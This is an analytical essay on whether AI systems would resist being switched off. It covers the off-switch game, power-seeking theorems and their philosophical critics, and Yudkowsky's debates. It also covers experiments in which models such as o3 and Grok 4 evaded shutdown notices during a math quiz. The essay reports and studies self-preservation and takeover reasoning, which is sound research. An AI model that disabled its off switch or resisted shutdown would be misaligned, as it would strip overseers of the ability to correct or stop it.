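- Even a very intelligent machine is physically vulnerable.
- People could build a second machine whose only job was to stop the first.

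LeCun thought Russell's example mattered only in "a fantasy world" where people could design superintelligent machines and were still "ridiculously stupid" about their objectives.

His reasons are better than his tone suggests, and most of them correspond to research programs in AI safety. His point about finishing the job holds for one cup of coffee but not for a standing order, such as keeping an office supplied with coffee, and businesses give many standing orders. Putting a safeguard into the objective amounts to raising c. In the 10 percent example, an 11-point penalty for touching the switch would be enough to protect it. But the designers have to think of the switch, the person who might press it, and every other way the robot could avoid being off. Russell objects to fixed objectives because competent people leave things out, so his argument doesn't depend on the designers being stupid.

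Adding safeguards later is also difficult because a robot with a fixed goal has the same sort of reason to prevent people from changing its goal as to prevent them from switching it off. If its goal is no longer to fetch coffee, it will fetch less of it. LeCun's remaining reasons, about physical vulnerability and a second machine, concern the practical question of whether people could overpower a machine that resisted being switched off.

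By the end, both men had shifted their positions somewhat. LeCun had first claimed that machines wouldn't have such drives, and later that competent designers would control them. Russell's example shows that an optimal agent can have a reason to harm someone without any malice, but it can't show that real designers would build such an agent. Bengio's last point concerned which safeguards people would need and when, which nobody had worked out.

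### Paying a robot to accept shutdown

Rewarding the robot for letting people switch it off, an obvious safeguard, can give it bad incentives. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 100 points. If being switched off is worth 99, the robot gains slightly by disabling the switch. If it is worth 101, the robot gains by getting itself switched off as soon as possible, perhaps by frightening someone into pressing the button. At exactly 100, the robot is indifferent, so it has no reason either to disable the switch or to keep it working.

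Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues ran into this problem in 2015, when they tried to modify a machine's goal so that it would allow shutdown and otherwise behave as before. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best that Soares's team could achieve was a robot that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors, who included Russell, proposed making the robot unsure of what people want.

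### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering a plan that would be worth some amount U to the human, and U may be negative. The robot's goal is to do as much good for the human as possible, but it doesn't know U and has only probabilities for it. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
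- It can defer, which means announcing the plan and waiting. The human then either lets the plan go ahead, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A human who knows the value of U and always chooses well will allow the plan when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Deferring to that human is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of the larger of U and 0 over everything the robot thinks possible. Acting at once is worth E[U], the plain average of U. Deferring is never worse than either alternative, because it keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones.

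Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its plan is worth +10 and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by leaving the switch working, which scores 4 points more than the next best option. It does so because the human's decision is useful information about whether the plan is good, not because it has any built-in respect for authority.

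#### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of plan it is. A good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − e, and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

Deferring beats acting at once, which is worth 2, only if e is below 0.4. If the human decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 1, so the robot does better by ignoring the switch.

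Certainty has a similar effect. In the table, the stakes stay at +10 and −10, and only the robot's confidence that its plan is good changes.

| Robot's confidence in its plan | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect human | Deferring wins if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot gains by deferring only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot thinks it is. A completely certain robot gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect human, and it loses by deferring to one who ever makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot certain of the human's preferences has a reason to bypass any human who is not perfectly rational.

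In their model, the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which is more realistic than a fixed error rate. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

σ² × (how sharply the human's choice responds to U) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

The robot's incentive to let itself be switched off therefore grows with its uncertainty and with the human's good sense, and shrinks as the stakes it expects rise. A robot should sometimes ignore the switch. The paper's example is a self-driving car carrying an unsupervised toddler, who should not be able to turn it off.

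#### What the game assumes

The result depends on the robot having the goal of benefiting the human, whatever that turns out to involve. A robot that cares only about coffee learns nothing useful from the human's opinion, so it treats a person reaching for the switch as just another physical hazard. The game therefore shows what a machine would do if designers had already solved a large part of the alignment problem, but not how to give a machine such a goal or the right amount of doubt about what benefits the human.

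The paper also shows that a robot with more uncertainty than the facts justify creates less value for its owner, and that the loss grows as the robot has more possible actions to choose from. Companies would thus have a commercial reason to build more confident machines. The paper points out another weakness, which is that the robot can learn about U only from whether the human switches it off. A robot that could learn about U in other ways might disable the switch, learn what it wanted to know, and then decide for itself.

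Russell's own work is an exception to his statement that machines will acquire self-preservation from "any" objective. He was writing about fixed objectives, which the game is meant to replace, and his statement is much closer to the truth for those. But the game also partly supports LeCun, since it shows that resistance depends on the design and that a better design might remove the incentive to resist.

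### What most goals have in common

Skeptics could say that the coffee robot example was made up to produce the wanted answer. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what would happen across all possible goals. They cite LeCun and Zador's article, the 2019 debate, and Pinker's podcast with Russell when discussing the suspicion that worries about power-seeking come from treating machines like people.

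Their agent moves among a finite number of situations, called states, and collects a reward in each one. A reward function, which sets the reward for each state, represents the agent's goal. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the agent as much reward as possible. Turner and his co-authors take any reward function, shuffle which state gets which reward, and count how many of the shuffled versions make a given action optimal. They say that "most reward functions" favor one action over another when at least half of the shuffles on which the two actions differ favor the first.

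Suppose an agent can finish in any one of ten states, one of which is "off", and each state gives a different reward. If the rewards are shuffled among the states, "off" gets the highest reward in one out of ten shuffles. In the other nine, an agent that cares about the distant future as much as the present does better by staying on until it reaches a state with a higher reward. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" gives the example of the video game Pac-Man. If the player dies by going left, most reward functions favor going another way, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

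"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by how well an optimal agent would do from a given state, averaged over possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the off state gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can choose the better of two states gets 2/3. The paper counts one state as having more options than another if its options include a relabeled copy of the other's, and proves that the state with more options has at least as much power for most reward functions.

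An optimal agent need not seek power, though. In one of the paper's examples, the route to a state with more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because the other route takes most agents to their goals more directly.

The theorems apply to perfectly optimal agents that can see everything relevant in a finite world. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They point out that trained systems are rarely optimal and that many real tasks hide information from the agent, and they caution that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent systems will seek power. Russell's article can fairly be criticized for having no such caveat. He writes that a superintelligent machine will already have taken steps to prevent people from switching it off, but the theorems establish only a tendency among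 idealized agents.

### Counting goals and predicting behavior

Shuffling the rewards counts every arrangement equally, but designers don't choose goals at random. The philosopher David Thorstad bases his main objections on this and related points. Bostrom had argued that because power helps with many goals, many intelligent agents would pursue it. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this step can fail when an agent has more than one goal. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger premise, that machines would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

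Thorstad makes three criticisms of the theorems themselves. The first is that they address the wrong step. Avoiding shutdown explains why people might fail to stop a machine that was already dangerous, but not why it would be dangerous in the first place. This is a good objection to treating the theorems as a complete argument for catastrophe, but it doesn't support the claim that machines would have no reason to resist shutdown, which is the claim the theorems address.

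His second criticism is a puzzle he calls Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single off state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that the agent will go there under most reward functions. Either this works and the danger is easy to fix, or a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, which would mean that counting states was never a good way to predict behavior.

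With one off state and nine others, off is best in 10 percent of shuffles. If "off" is split into ninety versions and the other nine states stay the same, some version of off is best in about 91 percent, even though nothing in the outside world has changed. So the fraction of reward functions that favor an action isn't the probability that a real machine will take it.

The third criticism is that shuffling an agent's goals reveals little about the goals it actually has. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder were also options, most shuffles would make him a criminal of some kind. But his honesty isn't luck, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. He thinks good behavior would likewise be no accident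 in a machine with a decent capacity for moral learning and reasonable training.

Thorstad's example works against anyone who reads the theorems as a forecast. Turner and colleagues had already conceded much of the point, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But the example assumes that training shapes a machine's values about as reliably as upbringing shapes a decent person's. Many people who worry about AI doubt that, so the dispute becomes one about how well training works.

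Other philosophers have questioned the thesis that different goals have common subgoals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks which choices rationality would favor if an agent's desires were random. He finds biases toward leaving less to chance, keeping one's desires and, as Thorstad reports, keeping options open. But Gallow argues that removing humans might close off options, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to deal with. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for a subgoal to "promote" a goal, and argues that neither of the two main kinds of answer supports the dangerous form of the thesis. In the coffee example, staying on promotes the goal by raising the chance of coffee. The meaning is less clear for open-ended goals, which may have no obvious baseline for comparison.

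In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, their claim weakens the argument that a machine would resist retraining. It doesn't affect the coffee robot example, because the robot has to stay on to achieve its current goal.

### Why survival is the strongest case

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney defends part of the original idea in reply to Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He compares the outcomes an agent could bring about in different situations, together with their probabilities. An agent has more power in one situation than in another if it could produce everything it could produce in the other, and more. He proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the situation with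 more power in this sense.

Survival fits the definition. A destroyed agent can do nothing more, so only one future is open to it. A surviving agent could usually bring about the same future by doing nothing, and it has other choices too. Surviving is therefore at least as good as being destroyed for almost any goal, and better for many.

This argument is more robust than counting shuffles because it compares a set of options with a larger set that contains it, so dividing the off state into ninety versions makes no difference. The important exception is a goal that is partly about the switch. If a machine's goal includes people being able to turn it off, then staying on against their wishes and doing nothing is a worse outcome than shutting down when they ask. Soares and Hadfield-Menell were trying to specify such a goal.

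Tarsney concedes that his result may predict little. In nearly all real choices, each option closes off something the other leaves open, so neither gives more power in his sense. A machine that stayed on against orders, for instance, might lose its owners' trust and its access to money and computers. He also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, meaning it always picks the option with the best average result by its own standards. He calls this a substantive assumption and is skeptical of the usual arguments for it.

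He thinks convergence is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that could have everything faces few trade-offs. This partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, who fear that kind of machine. But it also means the theory is least predictive for the machines people can study now.

### From ideal agents to trained ones

Many different goals could earn a language model the same scores in training, and the model need not pursue any of them perfectly. In 2022, Turner and a co-author extended the theorems to a broad class of agents that needn't be optimal. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár argued in 2023 that an agent with one of the goals that fit its training would be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This brings the theory closer to real agents, but the conclusion still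 depends on which of those goals an agent is likely to learn.

Turner has since argued that trained systems don't optimize reward. If he is right, a theorem about maximizing reward may describe agents that training doesn't produce. A trained system could still have goals, and the coffee argument would apply to any goal that shutdown would interfere with, if the system pursued it with enough foresight.

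The theory therefore only partly answers the objection that machines will have no reason to protect themselves unless people build in an instinct. The objection fails as Pinker and LeCun stated it, because an ordinary goal is enough to supply a reason. But the theory doesn't rule out the position LeCun had reached by the end of the 2019 exchange, that the reason may be weak and designers may be able to outweigh it. In the coffee example, whether that is so depends on how much the machine loses by disabling the switch and how likely somebody is to use it, and no theorem provides those numbers for a real system. *The Veto Variable* treats it as an open empirical question whether today's most advanced models represent shutdown as a loss at all, and researchers have begun to test how such models behave when told that somebody is about to shut them down.

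## Long chains of reasoning: Yudkowsky's replies and the demand for testable claims

A machine that resists being switched off is only one step toward human extinction. Somebody also has to build a superintelligence, it has to end up with goals nobody intended, and people have to fail to stop it. In 2023 Pinker complained that the case for risk consists almost entirely of such steps, in a paragraph that Cowen reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*. People who fear AI, he wrote, start with a couple of assumptions and add "one dubious assumption after another" until they are far beyond anything experience supports. He said that each link in the chain "exponentiates our ignorance". Cowen called the paragraph harsh but said his own view was not far from it.

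### Six steps at 80 percent

Suppose the case for catastrophe needs six steps, and someone thinks each is 80 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. So a person can find every step likely and still think catastrophe probably won't happen.

The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. At 70 percent per step the overall probability is 12 percent, and at 90 percent it is 53 percent. Two people who differ by 20 points on each step therefore differ more than fourfold on the conclusion, which is a fair reading of what Pinker meant about ignorance.

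Multiplying the probabilities of the steps weakens the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain much more than the claim that it is worth preparing for, since a 26 percent chance of losing everything is still a good reason to prepare. Six steps would have to average about 99.1 percent each to give a 95 percent chance of catastrophe.

Pinker's paragraph came from an email discussion with the political writer Richard Hanania, who published the exchange. A commenter on Hanania's site thought that Pinker had given good reasons not to be convinced by the arguments but no argument that there was no risk, and that spending some money to reduce the risk was still reasonable. Pinker also accused believers of ignoring the countless nuisances of the human and physical world. He is right that these would hinder a machine's plans, but they would also hinder people's plans for controlling the machine.

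### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have answered Pinker's paragraph directly, but he had already attacked this kind of arithmetic in a March 2016 Facebook post about Donald Trump.

The statistician Nate Silver had written in August 2015 that Trump needed to get through six stages to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50 percent chance, so that the total came to about 2 percent. By the following March, Trump had got through four. Silver's method gave him a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74 percent. Yudkowsky admitted that a low estimate in August might not have been crazy. His complaint was about the method, which he called the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy", and he thought people who use it tend to make three mistakes:

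- They don't adjust the later probabilities enough. Anyone estimating the fifth stage has to imagine a world where Trump has already won the first four, and in that world he is a much stronger candidate than he looked at the start.
- They forget that there may be several routes to the same place. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Silver's last stage, a fight at the convention, never took place because Trump already had enough delegates.
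- They avoid extreme numbers. Someone who won't say 95 percent about anything can make any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

The first mistake could easily affect estimates of AI risk. If a company has built a superintelligence with the wrong goals and nobody has noticed, its safety methods must be poor, so people's chances of stopping the machine are lower than they seemed before anyone built it. The table shows the six steps with illustrative corrections.

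| Treatment of the six steps | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 80% each, all necessary | 26% |
| One step turns out to be unnecessary | 33% |
| Later steps become likelier (80, 85, 90, 90, 95 and 95%) | 50% |
| Each step has a backup route that works half the time | 53% |

These corrections can double the answer, which is a substantial reply to Pinker. None of them gets near 95 percent.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that the same trick can inflate an event's probability when someone lists alternative routes to it. Someone who lists ten independent ways for AI to kill everyone and gives each a moderate-sounding 10 percent will get 65 percent. If each really has a 1 percent chance, the right answer is just under 10 percent. Someone who says survival needs ten things to go right, and gives each an 80 percent chance, will get an 11 percent chance of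 survival and will have made the mistake Yudkowsky found in Silver.

Jeff Kaufman, one of Yudkowsky's targets, had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Yudkowsky called his calculation "absolutely ridiculous" and hinted that skeptics list extra stages because they want a low number. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely, and that he would love cryonics to work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), he accepted that Yudkowsky had described a way to get predictions wrong. But he wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. Another commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who said its best forecasters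 broke questions into stages all the time.

Kaufman had the stronger argument in this exchange. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and the mistakes come from the numbers people put in. Yudkowsky made a good case for checking those numbers, but he also said that he had never used this style of reasoning and that nobody else should. As a result, a skeptic can't tell which of his steps is supposed to be 99 percent certain.

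Yudkowsky came closest to answering Pinker's objection in his reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, who had asked why some nightmares kept people awake and others didn't. On Econlib, Yudkowsky listed the premises behind his fear, starting with orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and asked Caplan which one he denied. This is a useful way to find a disagreement, but it favors the person who made the list. Caplan could accept each premise as probable and still reject the conclusion, which is Pinker's point.

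### Chollet and the limits of a clever brain

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He thought that intelligence is always specialized for some problem, body and environment, and that most human problem-solving ability lies in civilization rather than in individual brains. He expected bottlenecks to slow any system that improved itself. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in a reply published by MIRI. He said at the start that he would only judge whether Chollet's arguments were valid, and would not try to make the whole case for an explosion.

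Chollet had relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. From this he concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky answered by comparing ways to predict coin flips. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is ideal for one particular coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession adjusts to past flips, so after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives heads a chance of 151/227, or about two-thirds. It will do well with any biased coin after a few hundred flips. But if a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the rule stays near 50 percent, while a person soon spots the pattern. Each of these predictors works in more kinds of world than the one before. None would beat chance in a purely random universe, but ours is not purely random.

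This is a better answer to Kelly and Pinker than Russell's argument about chimpanzees, because it explains what "more general" means. It doesn't show that any real machine will be more general than a person.

Chollet also argued that if intelligence mattered so much, very intelligent people should have taken over the world already. Yudkowsky replied that humans all share nearly the same design. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, so the variation among humans is weak evidence about what else is possible, just as the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket didn't keep people from reaching the Moon. His favorite evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed everything humans had learned about Go after three days of playing against itself. He saw no strong reason why a more general system couldn't do the same with scientific reasoning.

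The rules of Go are exact, so a program can play millions of games without real-world experiments, and the result of each game is certain. But an AI trying to find out which drug works has to wait for cells to grow.

Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, bottlenecks might limit the speedup in progress to 50 times, which he said would still be a lot. By Amdahl's law, a fiftyfold gain requires that only about 2 percent of the work, such as waiting for experiments, fails to speed up. If the share were 10 percent, the gain would be just under tenfold. METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest that the share of work that doesn't speed up can be large.

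Yudkowsky correctly refuted Chollet's claim that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor, since the world economy has done roughly that for a long time. But an economy growing at 3 percent a year takes 23 years to double, which is too slow to call an explosion. He also broadly accepted that science had lately progressed at a steady rate, and blamed human bureaucracy for this.

Yudkowsky refuted Chollet's claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible, but left open the possibility that it would be slow. Settling that question requires knowing the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which is roughly how much extra intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identified these returns as the key issue, and he referred Chollet's readers to it.

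### Four hours with Stephen Wolfram

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created Mathematica, debated Yudkowsky for more than four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in November 2024. According to the podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Wolfram acknowledged that AI might pose risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behavior that Yudkowsky fears.

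Wolfram's favorite idea is computational irreducibility, which holds that for many processes the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. From this, Wolfram (2023) inferred in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* that no finite amount of automation could use up all the computations there are to do, though he allowed that people might not care about the ones left over. The idea helps both sides of the debate about AI's dangers. It limits how far ahead even a superintelligence could see, so a perfect plan for taking over the world may be impossible. But it also means that nobody can be sure what a trained network will do without running it, which for Yudkowsky is most of the problem.

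Listeners disagreed about how well the conversation went. New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024) found it better than expected and thought the two men understood each other by the fourth hour. In *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a listener who already believed that AI would probably kill everyone was frustrated throughout the first hour. When Yudkowsky said that AI would do bad things, Wolfram tended to ask what "bad" was. Another listener remembered Yudkowsky complaining that it was like reporting a forest fire to someone who wanted to define fire.

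Wolfram later raised a real question. He accepted that small quirks of training could give a machine a goal nobody intended, but asked whether an arbitrary goal is usually lethal. He seemed to think of possible goals as being like the shapes of mollusk shells, which are many and strange but each find some place in the world. By the end he was telling Yudkowsky to make his rough calculations more rigorous, because they didn't share the same intuitions. The listener thought Yudkowsky had been trying to do that for three hours.

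The unanswered question is why a machine would pursue an ordinary goal so hard that people die. The listener could see why an AI told to build as much manufacturing capacity as possible would do this, but not why one asked to design a safe fusion reactor without building it would. A commenter tried another of Yudkowsky's examples, copying a strawberry cell by cell. The commenter argued that the job might take decades of technological development and that a nuclear war would ruin it, so the surest plan is to take control of the world first. The listener objected that disabling nuclear weapons would be easier. The commenter answered that countries would rebuild them, and that stopping every country from doing so amounts to taking over the world.

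This argument works if the machine cares about the last fraction of a percent of certainty. A machine satisfied with a good chance of a strawberry would start on the strawberry. Nobody in the exchange explained why training would produce the first kind of machine more often than the second. Someone who agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger listened for four hours and still said, "I don't yet have the feeling of truly understanding."

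### No fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), his best-known reply to skeptics, Yudkowsky asked them for testable claims. He cited a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke slowly filled a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10 percent of the time. A fire alarm works partly because it lets people leave without looking foolish, and Yudkowsky argued that nothing will do this for AI. He said the evidence will stay arguable until the machine exists, so people who plan to start worrying once the signs are clear will never start.

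Yudkowsky gave examples of how little warning experts have had of technological breakthroughs. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. Yudkowsky picked these cases because they supported his point, and he admitted that people also said "fifty years" when a technology really was fifty years away.

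His story about a conference is better evidence. A panel of famous AI researchers had mostly agreed that human-level AI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences where a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50 or 60 percent. Language models passed 90 percent in 2019, so the second panelist seems to have been right about the two years, though it was close.

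The silence suggests that the panel had no worked-out model behind "very far off". But Yudkowsky had no such model either. He wrote that nobody, himself included, could forecast the details, and that he had made up his scenario for concreteness. One reader, who thought AI was further off than Yudkowsky did, added that a lack of visible progress is still weak evidence that it isn't close. Yudkowsky was answering people who want to wait for certainty before doing anything, and like Russell's asteroid argument, his essay supports only the weak claim.

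### A long critique and a short reply

Yudkowsky talked for four hours with Wolfram, who was new to the subject, but gave much less time to a critic who had studied his views closely. In early 2023, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* went through one of his podcast interviews at great length. It argued, among other things, that progress toward general AI had been fast but smooth, and that new capabilities would bring "ordinary engineering challenges" rather than make existing alignment methods useless. Yudkowsky commented that it was rather long and asked the author to name the strongest part so that he could test a sample.

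That is a reasonable way for a busy person to handle a long document, but it affects what readers can learn from Yudkowsky's published replies. Many of them deal with newcomers' objections, and the best-read critics often got the shortest answers. After the Wolfram debate, listeners asked whether any recording existed of Yudkowsky arguing with an optimist who had read the relevant work. The best suggestions were a panel discussion and his exchanges with a programmer and a video-game streamer.

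The critique also made a prediction, as Pinker wanted the believers to do. If existing alignment methods fail badly when a more capable generation of models arrives, the prediction is wrong.

### Parables

The founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants AI to automate ordinary work, complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never set out their full case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nearly every chapter begins with a parable or is itself a story, and one of the book's three parts follows an imaginary AI called Sable until it wipes out humanity. The founders found it hard to say what the premises were, and saw no theory that data could refute. Pinker had made the same complaint, but the founders build AI for a living. They also have a commercial interest in being right, though that doesn't affect the argument.

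Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some outcomes are easier to predict than the paths to them. Nobody can predict where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. On this view, Sable's story is only one possible path, so finding flaws in it doesn't refute the predicted outcome. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2017, when he wrote that it is sometimes possible to say useful things about the consequences of an invention without knowing when it will come. The book's website also answers readers' questions chapter by chapter. Yudkowsky and Soares tell those who expect a clever machine to understand what its makers meant that it will know but not care.

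The ice cube is a good example of an outcome that can be predicted without knowing the details, but it doesn't explain how the authors know that the outcome of superintelligence is also easy to predict. People trust the forecast about ice because they have watched ice melt many times and because physicists have a theory of heat that has passed thousands of other tests, but no one has observed a superintelligence.

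Yudkowsky has also defended arguing from theory when all the data look reassuring. In a 2024 dialogue, a Ponzi scheme's spokesman tells worried investors to ignore elaborate theories and look at the evidence that everyone has received their money so far. A perfect record can indeed be worthless as evidence if the feared outcome would produce the same record until the last day. But investors also have other evidence, since they can ask to see the accounts and many other Ponzi schemes have collapsed.

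Suppose someone thinks it 50 percent likely that current methods would produce a dangerous superintelligence. If those methods would yield a well-behaved model 30 percent of the time when the danger is real and 90 percent of the time when it isn't, a well-behaved model should lower the estimate to 25 percent, and a badly behaved one should raise it to about 88. Now suppose that a model built with dangerous methods would behave just as well as a safe one while it was weak. Then neither good nor bad behavior in a weak model should change the estimate. Yudkowsky himself made the general point in 2007 that if one result would increase a person's confidence, the opposite result has to reduce it.

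Yudkowsky and Soares treat strange and hostile behavior by chatbots as support for their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they should also explain how good behavior would affect that case. Their partial answer is that the real test comes only once a machine is strong enough to win, and they compare it to a space probe that engineers can't repair after launch. Some of the book's defenders add that this holds even if AI improves gradually, because there still has to be a first machine that strong. That may be true, and it explains why the danger might be hard to test, but not how anyone could be nearly certain of the result.

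This partly answers the charge that nobody could refute the case. Researchers can test many of the steps, such as whether training gives models unintended goals and whether models resist being switched off, and a run of reassuring results should make the weak claim less worrying. But nobody can test in advance the step from those results to a machine that could defeat everyone, and the strong claim requires that step to have a probability close to 1.

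Yudkowsky's replies do little to supply testable claims. He is very good at showing that an argument for safety fails, and he correctly told Chollet's readers that a bad argument for a true conclusion is still a bad argument. But refuting every argument for safety would only leave someone not knowing whether AI is safe, with no reason to be 95 percent sure that it isn't.

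## Controlled experiments on self-preservation in language models

Researchers have now run dozens of experiments on whether machines resist shutdown, one of the testable steps. Until about 2024 both sides argued almost entirely without such tests, and *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) exaggerates only slightly when it says that the idea "used to sit purely in the realm of theory". In 2023 Perez and colleagues gave language models questionnaires, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). Larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and more training on human feedback increased the preference for avoiding shutdown. But questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how a model would act.

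The newer experiments bear on the objection that machines will have no reason to protect themselves unless somebody builds in a survival instinct, and on Cegłowski's complaint that nobody can test claims about AI risk.

### A math quiz with a shutdown notice

Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behavior in AI systems, asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of math problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

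Palisade then tried telling the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted 67 percent of the time when the instruction mentioned unfinished tasks, and 2 percent when it gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that stricter instructions raised Grok 4's resistance from 93 to 97 percent. Palisade varied both the wording and placement of the instruction, so the figures may come from different versions of the test.

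Thorstad doesn't find the high initial rates of resistance surprising, since Palisade had told the models to finish a task and gave them no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from the results. Nothing harmful was at stake, it was one study of one task, most of the persistent resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions have since removed it. The third reason is weaker than the others. Although Grok 4 was the only model that kept resisting after a plain request, the three models with the highest initial rates were also the three most capable, which is a bad sign for later models.

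### Google DeepMind's explanation

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, wrote clearer instructions for the quiz. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they rebuilt it and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown before the notice appeared | 7% |
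| A shutdown notice may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions, including the math problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No notice until the model has finished the problems | 100% |

The 7 percent looks worse than it is because the researchers counted any action except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early. Their figures therefore can't be compared directly with Palisade's. They also tried the priority instructions on o3 and o4-mini, with and without the threat of replacement, and saw no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs of each. Even with no failures in a thousand runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent.

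The researchers also read the model's written reasoning. In a third of its failures under the original instructions, the model wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. It failed less often after a warning, but it raised this possibility in 89 percent of those failures. One reader objected that the warning wasn't ambiguous, since a student who has been told to give up his pen when asked wouldn't hide it. One of the researchers answered that an escape room was a better comparison, because players who hear a voice announce that picking up the key will end the game early assume that the announcement is part of the game.

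Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain the behavior better than a "survival drive". They think the quiz shows a risk of accidents, where neither the user nor the model intends harm, and gives little evidence that the model pursues its own goals. They don't claim that their wording would work in every setting, and they allow that the model might still have a mild preference for survival.

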